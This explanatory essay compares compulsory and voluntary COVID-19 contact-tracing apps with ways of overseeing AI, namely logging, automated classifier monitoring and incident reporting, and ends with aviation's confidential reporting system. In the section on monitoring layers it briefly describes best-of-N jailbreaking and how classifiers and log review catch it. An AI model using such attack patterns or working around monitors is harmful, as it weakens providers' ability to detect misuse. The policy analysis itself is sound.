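# Mandatory or voluntary monitoring: what COVID-19 contact-tracing apps show about AI oversight

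## What contact-tracing apps and AI monitoring record, and the degrees of compulsion

Contact tracing slows the spread of an infectious disease by finding people who were near a patient and asking them to isolate or take a test before they infect anyone else. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments did part of this work through mobile phone apps. Most asked people to install the app, and a minority required it. Governments and AI companies now face similar choices about AI oversight. They must decide whether a company has to tell an outside body when one of its systems causes harm, and whether a business that uses a model may refuse to let the provider store and check its use. The worry in both fields is that voluntary participation yields too little data for monitoring to work.

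### From interviews to phones

In manual contact tracing, a health worker asks the patient where they went, how they travelled and whom they met, then tries to reach those people. The World Health Organization's guideline on contact tracing describes it as identifying, monitoring and supporting contacts. *Exploring the Drivers and Barriers to Uptake for Digital Contact Tracing* (Chen and Thio, 2021) points out that interviews take time and patients forget. Patients may also be unable to name strangers they were near, such as the person in the next seat on a bus.

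Delays in contact tracing mattered for COVID-19 because people could pass on the virus before they felt ill. In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the timing of infection in 40 pairs of people where one had very probably infected the other. On average, the second person was infected five days after the first, while symptoms took about five and a half days to appear. They estimated that between a third and a half of transmission came from people who did not yet feel ill. These early estimates had wide margins, but they clearly implied that a health worker who starts from a sick patient and then spends days telephoning contacts will reach many of them after they have become infectious. For influenza, where one case follows another very quickly, WHO (2026) advises against contact tracing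 except for the first cases of a new strain.

Ferretti and colleagues proposed an app to replace "a week's work of manual contact tracing" with an instant signal. Phones running such an app exchange short Bluetooth signals when they come close to each other, and each keeps a temporary record of the encounter. When one owner tests positive, the system warns the owners of phones that were nearby and advises them to quarantine. Some systems match the contact records on a health authority's server (a centralised design), and others match them on each user's phone (a decentralised one). Exposure notification is the form that warns users without telling the authorities who met whom. Apple and Google built the version that most countries adopted.

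Bluetooth records who was near whom but not where, and some governments wanted locations as well. New Zealand's app began with venue check-in, in which visitors used their phones to scan QR codes displayed in shops and buses. This was easy to understand, but people could easily forget to scan. The app added Bluetooth only in December 2020. India's Aarogya Setu combined Bluetooth with GPS, which is less accurate indoors and can expose a person's daily routine. In China, each resident carried a personal code. Guards scanned it at checkpoints, and a central database returned green, yellow or red. *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification*, by Masel, Petrie and colleagues, several of whom had worked on such schemes, describes how Singapore gave small Bluetooth tokens to people without smartphones.

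*Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (Seto, Challa and Ware, 2021) describes Corona 100m, a South Korean app that a private developer built after the government released data about patients. It alerted users who came within 100 metres of a place an infected person had visited. The underlying data came from phone location logs, card payments and surveillance cameras. Payment records and camera footage accumulate even when a person leaves their phone at home or doesn't scan a QR code.

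### Three layers of AI monitoring

Monitoring of an AI system after its release consists of logging, the provider's automated checks, and incident reporting. These layers differ in who holds the data and who is monitored.

A log is an automatic record of what the system received, what it produced and what it did. The company that provides the model usually holds it. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy that took effect on June 9, 2026 at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the record of a customer who reaches the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud stays in that cloud. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a newer arrangement, now being phased in, that would let business customers keep the record in cloud storage they control. Investigators need the log to reconstruct a model's failure, but it also contains the customer's prompts, which may include trade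 secrets or medical files. Some businesses therefore buy access under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after processing them.

The automated checks look for misuse and malfunction in that traffic. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which classifiers, programs trained to recognise harmful content, screen prompts and answers. Slower, more thorough classifiers then re-examine whatever the first ones flagged, and other programs periodically review the accumulated logs. Real-time screening can run without a lasting record, but reviewing past logs requires one. Anthropic's example of a pattern that shows only across many requests is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, each of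 which may look unremarkable, in the hope that one gets through. In this layer the provider, or its cloud partner, holds the data, and the customer is the main party being monitored. Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers may open one when, for example, the automated systems have flagged it.

In incident reporting, the company is the one being monitored. It reports AI incidents to a regulator or another outside body, which holds the reports. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits, though each law has its own narrower definition. Reports typically cover when the event happened, which system was involved, whom it harmed and what probably caused it. The public AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from anyone, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development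 (OECD) compiles a monitor of incidents from news coverage.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how well companies run these layers. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that about half indicated a dedicated process for responding to incidents. They found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses (events that could have become incidents but did not), although older high-risk industries collect these routinely.

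A person with a contact-tracing app on their phone is more like an AI company's customer than the company itself. An AI developer with a duty to report is more like a hospital that must notify the authorities of certain diseases.

### A ladder of compulsion

Between a free choice and a criminal penalty there are several intermediate steps, and both fields have used most of them.

| Rung | Contact tracing | AI monitoring | Described by |
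|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in: outside unless one joins | Germany's Corona-Warn-App, on the Apple and Google system, whose terms forbid governments to make use mandatory | Anyone may send a report to the AI Incident Database | Chen and Thio; Sidhu and colleagues |
| Opt-out: inside unless one leaves | Bluetooth exchange switched on by default, which Apple and Google could have offered and did not | Eligible businesses may, for a limited time, use Claude Fable 5.2 without the default 30-day storage | Masel and colleagues; Anthropic |
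| Condition of access: no law, but no entry without it | China's health code, for public transport and many buildings | Anthropic's rule of June 2026: no storage, no use of its most capable models | Ferretti and colleagues; Anthropic |
| Legal duty: a penalty for refusing | Qatar's Ehteraz app, on pain of three years in prison or a fine of up to $55,000 | California's SB 53, which obliges frontier developers to report critical safety incidents | Chen and Thio; Sidhu and colleagues |
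| Collection without the person's participation | South Korea's use of phone, card and camera records | The OECD's monitor, compiled from news coverage | Seto and colleagues; Sidhu and colleagues |

The pandemic example of opt-out was never adopted. Only Apple and Google, which controlled the phones' operating systems, could have made the exchange of signals the default. Masel and colleagues consider this the most straightforward way to raise participation while leaving users in control, since an infected user would still have had to agree before any warning went out. The companies chose opt-in, even though Apple's service for finding lost devices uses Bluetooth similarly and is opt-out. In the AI example, customers can opt out only with permission from Anthropic, which decides who is eligible and can withdraw the arrangement.

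The degree of compulsion can also change over time. Turkey at first required its app only for people who had tested positive, and later for all citizens. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped a data retention requirement, a change that Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes to pushback from business customers. Real-time classifiers still screen all traffic, including traffic from customers whose data is not retained.

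Official labels are a poor guide to how compulsory an app was. Researchers classify the same Chinese app differently, though none of them has the facts wrong. Ferretti and colleagues write that it "was not compulsory but was required" for moving between city quarters and using public transport. Seto and colleagues list it as voluntary, with a note that people needed it to move around cities. Chen and Thio class it as effectively mandatory. The government said that it had not made the app mandatory, but residents without a green code could not go about their ordinary daily lives. India's app was also officially voluntary, except for residents of containment zones and all government and private-sector employees, which covered most people. The label "mandatory" can be just as misleading, because a government may announce a requirement and never enforce it.

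What a person loses by refusing is a more informative measure, and two programmes on the same rung can differ greatly on it. A Chinese resident who refused the health code lost access to buses and the office. A business that refused Anthropic's storage rule in June 2026 lost access to the newest models but kept the earlier ones under its existing zero data retention (ZDR) terms. That could be a serious commercial handicap, but it is far less pressure than being kept off transport and out of work.

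### Uptake, coverage and effectiveness

Uptake, coverage and effectiveness are separate quantities, and a programme can do well on one and badly on another. Yet people arguing about compulsion often treat the number of users as a measure of success.

Uptake is the share of the whole population that actively uses a tool, but it is hard to measure and compare. For most countries, Chen and Thio could find only the number of downloads, which includes people who installed an app and never opened it again. Countries also defined their targets differently. Australia aimed for 40% of its population, while the United Kingdom aimed for 80% of smartphone owners, which would be 64% of the population in a country where four in five people own a smartphone.

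Coverage is the share of relevant events that the tool records. For an app the events are contacts, and an app can record a contact only if both people are using it. Ferretti and colleagues write the efficacy of app-based tracing as a product:

efficacy = u² × d × r

Here u is the share of the population using the app, d is the probability that the app detects an infectious contact between two users, and r is the fraction by which a warning reduces the contact's infectiousness. The first two terms give coverage, the share of infectious contacts that the app detects. With 60% uptake and 80% detection, coverage is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 29%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because app users tend to have friends and relatives who use the app too.

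A monitoring tool is effective to the extent that it reduces the harm it is meant to prevent, which for a contact-tracing app is infection. Masel and colleagues count six points at which a warning can fail. Both people must have the technology, the system must judge the exposure risky, the infected person must get a timely diagnosis, the warning must go out quickly, and the person who receives it must change their behaviour in time. If each step succeeds 80% of the time and the steps are independent, transmission falls by 26%. At 40% per step, it falls by 0.4%. Universal adoption would remove the first two points of failure, and with the other four still at 80%, transmission would fall by 41%. Compulsion can push people to install an app, but it does not speed up a slow laboratory and does little for a worker who cannot afford to stay at home. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*,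 a news summary, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) found that a lack of financial and practical support hindered compliance with isolation rules.

The same distinctions apply to AI. Uptake is the share of companies that take part in a reporting scheme, or of customers who accept storage. Coverage is the share of incidents, or of uses of a model, that leave a record. A provider can log a great deal and still miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of operational incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Effectiveness is the harm that people prevent because of the record, and it depends on whether staff can work through many alerts and whether companies change their systems afterwards.

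Supporters of compulsion argue that these tools fail when too many people or companies stay out, and that the reliable way to bring them in is to make participation a legal duty or a condition of access. Supporters of voluntary participation argue that people cooperate more fully, and companies report more candidly, when they trust the system and are free to refuse. A third group would redesign the tools to give useful warnings without building the central record that makes people want to refuse.

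## The case for compulsory use: partial participation loses most of the data

A contact-tracing app records a contact only when both people use it, so anyone who opts out also leaves gaps in the records of the users they meet. Supporters of compulsory use cite this lost data and add the legal argument that requiring people to run an app restricts them less than a lockdown does. In AI, where the monitored party is usually a company, the case for compulsion depends more on who is harmed when a company discloses a failure and who learns from it.

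### What a missing user costs

If uptake is p and people mix at random, users are no more likely than anyone else to meet other users. Each person in a given contact then has a chance p of using the app, so the chance that both do is p × p, or p².

Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues report in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* that the app for England and Wales had about 16.5 million regular users, or 28% of the population. If people mix at random, an app with 28% uptake can record about 8% of contacts. At 56% uptake it can record 31%, and at 80% it can record 64%. Doubling the number of users quadruples the data. Each percentage point of uptake adds more coverage than the one before, because a new user can exchange signals with everyone who has already joined. Going from 28% to 29% adds about 0.6 points of coverage, while going from 80% to 81% adds 1.6. To record half of all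 contacts, about 71% of the population must use the app.

In practice app users cluster together, partly because app use varies with age, income and nationality. Burgio, Steinegger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of homophily on digital proximity tracing*, model this clustering with a parameter for how freely users and non-users mix. In their model, the chance that a user's contact also uses the app rises from p to p + r(1−p). Multiplying by p gives the share of contacts that the app can record:

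coverage = p² + r·p(1−p)

Here r is the correlation between the two people's use of the app, not the r in Ferretti and colleagues' formula. It is 0 under random mixing and 1 if users meet only other users. With p = 0.28 and r = 0.2, coverage is about 12%, compared with 8% under random mixing.

The true correlation may be much higher. Burgio and colleagues cite Swiss data in which about 70% of app users' contacts also had the app, when national uptake was 20%. If that holds for contacts in general, r is about 0.6 and the app could record 14% of contacts instead of 4%, which still leaves 86% unrecorded. The share of contacts recorded can't exceed uptake, however tightly users cluster, so an app with 28% uptake misses at least 72% of contacts. This limit is the firmest part of the case for compulsion because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how people mix.

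Some recorded contacts never lead to a warning that anyone acts on. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of infected users report and that 60% of the people warned stay at home. Leaving aside contacts that Bluetooth misses, the figures are:

| Uptake | Contacts recorded, random mixing | Contacts recorded, r = 0.2 | Contacts recorded and acted on, r = 0.2 (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 8% | 12% | 4% |
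| 56% | 31% | 36% | 11% |
| 80% | 64% | 67% | 20% |

Assuming that half of users report a positive test is fairly generous. Fosch, Aleta and Moreno (2023) collected real figures in *Characterizing the role of human behavior in the effectiveness of contact-tracing applications*. In Belgium 43% of users who tested positive notified their contacts, and in Switzerland between 20% and 40% did. In Finland 541 of 4,557 people with a positive test sent a warning, or 12%, though the 4,557 include people who didn't have the app. Fosch and colleagues conclude that reporting this low could severely limit an app's effectiveness even if most of the population installed it.

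This is a problem for compulsion, because people who install an app under threat of a fine may be less willing to report. But in the illustration above, reporting would have to fall from 50% to about 9% to cancel the gain from raising uptake from 28% to 80%, because uptake enters the calculation twice and reporting only once. This is consistent with the simulations in *Epidemic Spreading and Digital Contact Tracing* (2021), where the share of people using the app mattered more than the chance that tracing succeeded. A government can also make reporting compulsory, as Singapore did by requiring infected users to give the health ministry access to their Bluetooth records.

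Phone ownership sets a harder limit. About 70% of people in the UK used a smartphone in 2020, so even a perfectly enforced duty to use the app would have recorded only about half of contacts under random mixing. Reaching the bottom row of the table would also have required handing out devices, as Singapore did with its tokens.

Early surveys suggested that persuasion would be enough. Behavioural economists working with the Oxford modelling team found that 73.6% of potential users in the UK were likely to install an app, as were between 67.5% and 85.5% in France, Germany, Italy and the United States. Actual uptake was far lower. Kahnbach, Lehr and colleagues (2021), in *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development*, found that downloads of 21 voluntary European apps averaged 22.9% of the population. Even if every download had become an active user, only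 about 5% of contacts would have been between two users, assuming random mixing. Supporters of compulsion read the gap between stated intention and behaviour as evidence that most people had no deep objection to the app and just never got round to installing it. That may be true of many people, but the surveys can't separate inertia from second thoughts about privacy.

### What the models assumed, and how 56% became a threshold

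Ferretti and colleagues made much of the early scientific case for apps. Using growth rates from the first weeks of the epidemic in China, when cases doubled every five days, they estimated that each infected person infected two others on average. Stopping the epidemic therefore meant blocking at least half of transmission. Isolating people with symptoms could not do that alone, because so much transmission happened before symptoms appeared.

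The team wrote that their approach "avoids the need for coercive surveillance" because it could work with partial uptake, and that people should be democratically entitled to decide whether to adopt it. They did not conclude that governments should require the app. But they also noted that cases seemed to be growing faster in Western Europe than they had in China, and that if this was accurate, control through isolation and tracing alone would need near-universal use and near-perfect compliance. A supporter of compulsion can fairly question whether a voluntary programme could have achieved either.

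Hinch, Probert and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App*, then built a more detailed simulation for the British health service. They modelled a city of one million people who met in households, at work or school, and at random, for example on public transport. Cases doubled every three to three and a half days. The simulated app suppressed the epidemic if 80% of smartphone owners, or 56% of the population, used it.

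That result depends on several assumptions:

- People over 70 stay shielded at home after the lockdown ends.
- Users report symptoms themselves, and warnings go out without waiting for a test.
- The app registers 80% of contacts between users.
- Everyone who receives a warning isolates, with 2% dropping out each day.
- Apart from the shielded group, people go back to mixing as they did before the lockdown.

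The last assumption is pessimistic, since people were likely to keep some distance anyway. The assumptions about reporting and isolation were very optimistic, given the rates that Fosch and colleagues later collected. So the 56% figure applies to one set of conditions. In other models that Kahnbach and colleagues reviewed, the uptake needed for control was 30%, 40% or more than 90%, depending on how fast the virus spread and what other measures were in place.

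Hinch and colleagues also varied uptake from zero upwards and found no level below which the app was useless. Deaths fell in a roughly straight line as uptake rose, even though the share of contacts detected rises with the square of uptake (the p² rule). They explain that the size of an epidemic also responds non-linearly to lower transmission, and in their simulation the two effects roughly cancelled out.

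An app at 28% uptake collects about a quarter of the data of an app at 56%, but it would prevent about half as many deaths if deaths prevented rise in proportion to uptake. A count of recorded contacts leaves out the later infections that are avoided each time a warning prevents an infection.

Christophe Fraser, the senior author, told MIT Technology Review that his team had assumed low usage would achieve very little, since 10% of 10% is only 1%, but the simulations showed much larger benefits (quoted in jmason.ie's *Links for 2020-06-06*, 2020). A later model of Washington State by the same group, cited by LF Public Health (2020), found that 15% participation could reduce infections by about 8% and deaths by about 6%, even though 15% uptake covers just over 2% of contacts if people mix at random.

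This distinction disappeared from the public debate. The University of Oxford's press release, *Digital contact tracing can slow or even stop coronavirus transmission* (2020), rounded the figure for stopping the epidemic to "approximately 60%" and added in the same sentence that lower uptake would still reduce cases and deaths. It estimated that the app would avert one infection for every one or two users. PoliticsHome still reported that 56% of the population would need to use an app "for it to be effective", though it gave the per-user estimate further down. AlgorithmWatch's *Digital contact tracing apps* describes how the mainstream media repeated for months that apps would work only with uptake above 60%, a claim that does not appear in the Oxford study.

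The misreading could serve either side. If an app is worthless below 60%, a government whose voluntary app has stalled at 25% must either compel people to use it or give up. Under the linear result, the government has a modestly useful app that would work better with more users. The case for compulsion then depends on how many infections it would prevent beyond those the voluntary app already prevents. The voluntary app in England and Wales may have averted several thousand deaths.

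### A legal duty as the milder intrusion

Nolen, Balling and Stockebrandt (2021) made the legal case for compulsory use in *In Favour of a Legal Obligation to Use Contact Tracing Apps*, a paper for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank. They wrote in January 2021, when downloads had reached about 30% of the population in Germany and just under 20% in France and Italy. They asked why governments treated a Bluetooth app as too great an imposition when repeated restrictions had already caused heavy losses for restaurants, gyms and performers.

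EU law did not allow governments to require people to use a contact-tracing app. Under the e-Privacy Directive, which protects information on people's devices, an app needs freely given consent before it may store or read data there. Member states may make exceptions for reasons such as national security and defence, but not for public health. Nolen and colleagues proposed adding public health for the duration of an epidemic, and pointed out that the EU had amended its rules on medical devices within three weeks in April 2020. Even if the EU had adopted their proposal, Apple and Google's ban on mandatory use would still have been an obstacle to making Germany's app compulsory.

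Their main argument is about proportionality, the legal test of whether an intrusion is suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. They compare a compulsory app with a lockdown. The apps they have in mind exchange random codes, delete them after 14 days, and collect neither names nor locations, so in their view making one compulsory would limit the rights to privacy and data protection only slightly. Lockdowns severely limit the freedom to run a business, the right to property and the freedom to travel, while an uncontrolled epidemic threatens access to medical care. They see no reason why data protection should automatically outweigh these other rights. As a safeguard, the duty to use the app would end automatically with the pandemic, for instance by depending on a resolution of the national parliament.

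This argument has a lot of merit. A restaurant owner facing bankruptcy might reasonably find it strange that the state could close the business but could not require customers to carry an app. But the argument holds only if the app replaces the lockdown or at least shortens it. If restaurants stay shut and everyone must also run the app, the app is an extra intrusion, and the relevant comparison is between a lockdown with a compulsory app and a lockdown with a voluntary one.

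The simulations only partly support replacement. Hinch and colleagues kept people over 70 in what they called a partial lockdown. The version of their app that controlled the epidemic under even the fastest growth also quarantined the household members of each contact. It still put half as many people in quarantine as a full lockdown would, many of them uninfected. Requiring people to install an app is a mild intrusion, but the model's success depended on people obeying the app's warnings, and requiring them to obey every one would be much more intrusive. *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control*, a modelling study based on detailed records of real contacts, found that tracing could help control new outbreaks if masks and distancing had already lowered transmission, infected people isolated quickly, and compliance was high.

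Nolen and colleagues also compare countries. Taiwan, China, Singapore, South Korea and Japan had far fewer cases than Germany, France, Italy and the United States, and forecasters had cut their growth estimates by less. But these groups differ in more than their apps. Taiwan, which had the fewest cases per head, traced contacts through interviews and had no app of this kind. According to *What Ever Happened to Digital Contact Tracing?* (Kissick, Setzer and Schulz, 2020), China relied mainly on complete shutdowns of cities, and its surveillance system only supplemented them. Qatar had a compulsory app and more than twice as many confirmed cases per head as Germany, though far fewer deaths. Nolen and colleagues acknowledge Qatar as a counter-example and point to the crowded housing of its migrant workers, who would find it hard to follow a warning to keep away from others.

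A narrower version of their argument is still defensible. Hinch and colleagues found that even low uptake delayed a second lockdown, and that higher uptake delayed it further or avoided it. A compulsory app could therefore be milder than the extra weeks of lockdown it prevents. To justify compulsion this way, a government would need a credible estimate of how many weeks the app would prevent, but the estimates available in January 2021 came from models based on the assumption that nearly everyone would follow the app's advice.

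### Why companies would keep failures to themselves

An AI company can report an incident without anyone else taking part, so the squared participation rate in the contact-tracing formula does not apply. The argument for compulsory reporting is instead a free-rider problem. A company that discloses a failure is harmed by the disclosure, while its competitors, their customers and the public get most of the benefit.

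Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers each find a different fault in their own models. Disclosing a fault costs the developer $3 million in legal fees, lost sales and staff time. The disclosure saves each of the other nine $1 million, but the developer gains nothing from it because it already knows about the fault. If all ten disclose, each pays $3 million and saves $9 million. Yet each would do better by reading the others' reports and staying silent, and if all of them reason that way, none will disclose. A legal duty to report removes that option for everyone at once, so a company might support the duty even though it would not report alone. Customers who refuse to let a provider store their prompts pose a similar problem, since they protect their own secrets while relying on other customers' records to reveal new attacks.

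Companies have several reasons not to disclose safety incidents. The policy site ai-4-h.pages.dev (2026), which describes safety information as a public good, notes that opponents in a lawsuit may obtain documents about a failure. This gives companies a reason to discuss incidents only with their lawyers. Reports can also reveal how a model works. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on security incidents involving AI agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cites the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. Under a voluntary scheme, reporting also hurts a company's reputation, because the most candid company will appear to have the most accidents. Requiring every company to report makes that comparison fairer.

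The people harmed are often outside the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with corporate disclosures, distinguishes the companies that can prevent incidents from the people who suffer the harm. US companies must already tell investors about material risks, and the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as one rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. But this duty protects investors, so it may not cover a harm that never leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost revenue, however serious it is for the victim. A compulsory scheme can therefore leave much the same gap as a voluntary one if the law defines the reportable event too narrowly.

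The number of incidents that voluntary reporting misses is uncertain, because those that companies keep quiet about are hard to count. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examines two incident databases, finds that both rely on voluntary reports and offer no incentive to submit them, and infers that under-reporting is likely. That inference is reasonable, but it isn't based on a count of missing cases.

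Compulsory reporting need not be expensive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a company bears the cost only when an incident occurs, and that regulators can ask for less paperwork when the incident is minor. Most proposals also limit the duty. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents alongside a voluntary, anonymised database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines mandatory disclosure with legal protection for companies that come forward, including credit for those that disclose near misses. European aviation rules already work in roughly this way. They pair mandatory and voluntary reporting, require the removal of identifying details, and avoid punishing people for honest mistakes, so people risk less by reporting.

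The free-rider argument applies most strongly to near misses, because a failure that harmed nobody may be known only to the company. For the same reason, a legal duty to report is hardest to enforce for near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. The Act therefore requires companies to report events that victims or journalists may reveal anyway, but lets them withhold those that only they can see.

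## The case for voluntary use: consent, trust and candid reporting

A contact-tracing app helps only if its users carry their phones, take tests, report the results and stay at home when warned. Supporters of voluntary use argue that people are entitled to refuse a record of whom they meet, that governments cannot enforce most of the steps after installation, and that people who join under threat tend to do the minimum. The first argument would hold even if compulsion worked well, but the other two are predictions that evidence could refute. The case for voluntary channels for reporting AI incidents rests mainly on candour, because a company that fears punishment can file a report with no useful information in it.

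### The freedom to refuse

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the privacy regulators of the EU's member states. Its *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools* (2020) call large-scale monitoring of people's contacts "a grave intrusion into their privacy" that only voluntary adoption can make legitimate. They set a demanding standard for "voluntary." Users must accept each purpose separately, and infected users decide whether to upload anything. People who cannot or will not use the app must suffer no disadvantage. Governments may not use the app to check whether people are keeping to quarantine.

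These conditions rule out fining people for refusing the app or denying them access without it. A shop that turned away customers without the app would put them at a disadvantage even if no law required it to do so.

An app can be voluntary in the EDPB's sense without every user signing a consent form. EU law allows several legal bases for handling personal data, and the EDPB thought that a public-interest task laid down by law suited a health authority's app best. A parliament can therefore authorise the app and regulate its data while leaving everyone free not to use it. In a letter to the European Commission a week earlier, the EDPB (2020) conceded that apps work best when as many people as possible use them, but warned against using such laws to push people into it.

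Nolen and colleagues see only a slight limit on privacy where the EDPB sees a grave one. The EDPB doesn't explain why this intrusion could never be proportionate when a lockdown sometimes is. One possible reason is that a lockdown is too painful to outlast the emergency, whereas a system for recording contacts can stay in place without much notice and be put to new uses. The EDPB warns of this "ratchet effect" in its guidelines, and police in Singapore later used contact-tracing data in a criminal investigation.

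Governments already override consent in epidemics, most obviously when they quarantine people. Basu (2020), in *Effective Contact Tracing for COVID-19 Using Mobile Phones*, defends India's compulsory use of its app in certain situations as a legitimate public health measure in an emergency. But quarantine applies to people whom the authorities have some reason to think infectious, while a compulsory app monitors everyone, most of them healthy. On the other hand, quarantine takes away a person's liberty for up to two weeks, and running an app is a very small burden. Which difference matters more is a question of values that the EDPB's flat rule does not settle.

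Other ethical tests leave more room for trade-offs. Morley, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical guidelines for COVID-19 tracing apps*, require an app to be necessary, proportionate, scientifically valid and temporary. They also pose 16 questions about its purpose and design. An app does better if people can choose whether to install it and can change their minds about what they share. It does worse if it doubles as a passport for returning to work, or if the state can fine or jail people for not complying. In theory an ethical app satisfies all 16 questions, but Morley and colleagues expect countries to weigh them differently, so compulsion counts against an app but doesn't automatically disqualify it.

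Unpopular voluntary apps can also fail their test. One criterion is whether enough people will use the app, and they hold that an app that fails becomes unnecessary and therefore unethical. They compared Singapore's 25% download rate with "the 60% needed", repeating a threshold that the Oxford simulations did not find. If benefits rise roughly in line with uptake, as in those simulations, an app with 25% uptake could still pass.

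In *Ethics of instantaneous contact tracing using mobile phone apps* (2020), Parker, Fraser and colleagues, from the Oxford team behind the early modelling, accept an infringement of privacy if it is necessary or much more effective than the alternatives. The government must also minimise the intrusion, secure the data, disclose how it will use them, protect people from discrimination and limit the scope and duration. Their ideal is voluntary use with high uptake. If too few people joined, they would consider incentives such as free phone credit or a donation to charity, given evidence that more users would release large numbers of people from lockdown. They do not propose a legal duty to use the app, although their conditions would not clearly exclude one.

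They are also much more relaxed than the EDPB about conditions of access. They suggest that care homes, cafés and restaurants might be obliged to admit only people who can show they are low risk, and that this would give people another reason to use the app. The EDPB rules out that kind of pressure, and Morley and colleagues count it against an app.

### What a government can enforce

A guard at an office door can check that a phone has the app, but it is much harder to check that the app keeps working and that its user gets tested. *Caution and Criticism* (BBB National Programs, 2020) points out that users may accidentally switch off Bluetooth or leave their phones at home. At that time the Australian, French and British apps also failed to send the necessary signals from a locked iPhone, so even a willing user could stop taking part without noticing. A person who dreads two weeks of isolation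 can avoid taking a test, which leaves no result to report.

Some governments enforced later steps, as Singapore did with its duty to share Bluetooth records. Morley and colleagues describe how Poland made people returning from abroad send the police geotagged selfies from home, and how Hong Kong put electronic bracelets on people in quarantine. These two measures were possible because the authorities knew who was supposed to be at home. With exposure notification, the authorities don't know who has been warned, because the warning appears only on the user's phone. A government that wanted to enforce isolation after a warning would need a central list of the people warned.

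This undermines Nolen and colleagues' claim that a compulsory app would be mild. The app they have in mind collects no names, so no government could make people obey its warnings. An app that let a government compel isolation would have to collect names, which would make it much less mild.

Supporters of compulsion can reply that partial enforcement is still worthwhile. Inertia may have kept many people from installing a voluntary app, and it would probably keep many others from switching off a compulsory one. This argument is plausible for Bluetooth, which mostly needs no effort after installation, but much less so for isolation, which can cost someone two weeks' wages.

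### Compliance in form only

Compulsion may also change how people behave when nobody is checking. Someone who installed the app only to get past the office guard has less reason to report a positive test than someone who installed it to protect a grandparent.

Modest losses at several steps can cancel a large gain in installations. If a voluntary app has 28% uptake, half of infected users report, and 60% of the people warned stay at home, then under random mixing the app records about 8% of contacts and people act on 2.4% of all contacts. If a law got 80% of the population to install the app and they all behaved like the volunteers, people would act on 19%. But if only 60% of phones with the app were running it and with their owners, 30% of infected users reported, and 40% of the people warned stayed at home, active uptake would be 48%, the app would record 23% of contacts, and people would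 act on 2.8%. Idle phones cause the largest loss because the app records a contact only when both phones are running it.

These figures are invented and rather pessimistic. If just as many phones sat idle but people reported and isolated at the volunteers' rates, they would act on about 7% of contacts, nearly three times the voluntary figure. So the argument holds only if compulsion weakens cooperation at several steps at once, a possibility researchers have examined in experiments. Volunteers were not especially diligent either, as the low reporting rates collected by Fosch and colleagues show.

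A mandate can also fail to get people to install the app. Fortune (2020) reported in May that India had made its app a condition of train travel and entry to offices, with criminal penalties, yet fewer than 10% of Indians had downloaded it. Many Indians had no smartphone, so the figure is poor evidence that people resented the mandate. The same article quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, which warned that, on the evidence then available, mandatory use would undermine public trust.

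Parker and colleagues add that trust must be "well-founded", meaning that the programme has to deserve it. They suggest an oversight body that includes members of the public, and an algorithm that outsiders can audit. Voluntary use gives governments a practical reason to provide these safeguards, and that reason is much weaker when the law requires people to use the app. If people can delete the app, a minister who wants to use its data for something else risks losing the users the app needs.

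### How aviation collects candid reports

Companies can also comply in form only. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine safety-critical industries in the United States. When the road safety regulator's rules on defect documents were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed, sent confusing answers and insisted that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified. Clearer rules would have helped, but the companies plainly wanted to resist disclosure.

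The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes a different approach. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set it up in 1975, after the investigation of an airline crash the previous year had revealed that people in aviation were not sharing safety information, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, it arranged for the space agency NASA, which has no such powers, to receive the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

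1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an unsafe event or condition and sends the account to NASA. An identification strip on the form carries the reporter's details.
2. NASA screens the report. It refers crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. These reports keep their names.
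3. With any other report, NASA staff may use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. They then stamp it with the date and send it back without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes everything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the account. It alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes regular findings.

The returned strip takes the reporter's name out of NASA's files and gives the reporter dated proof of having filed.

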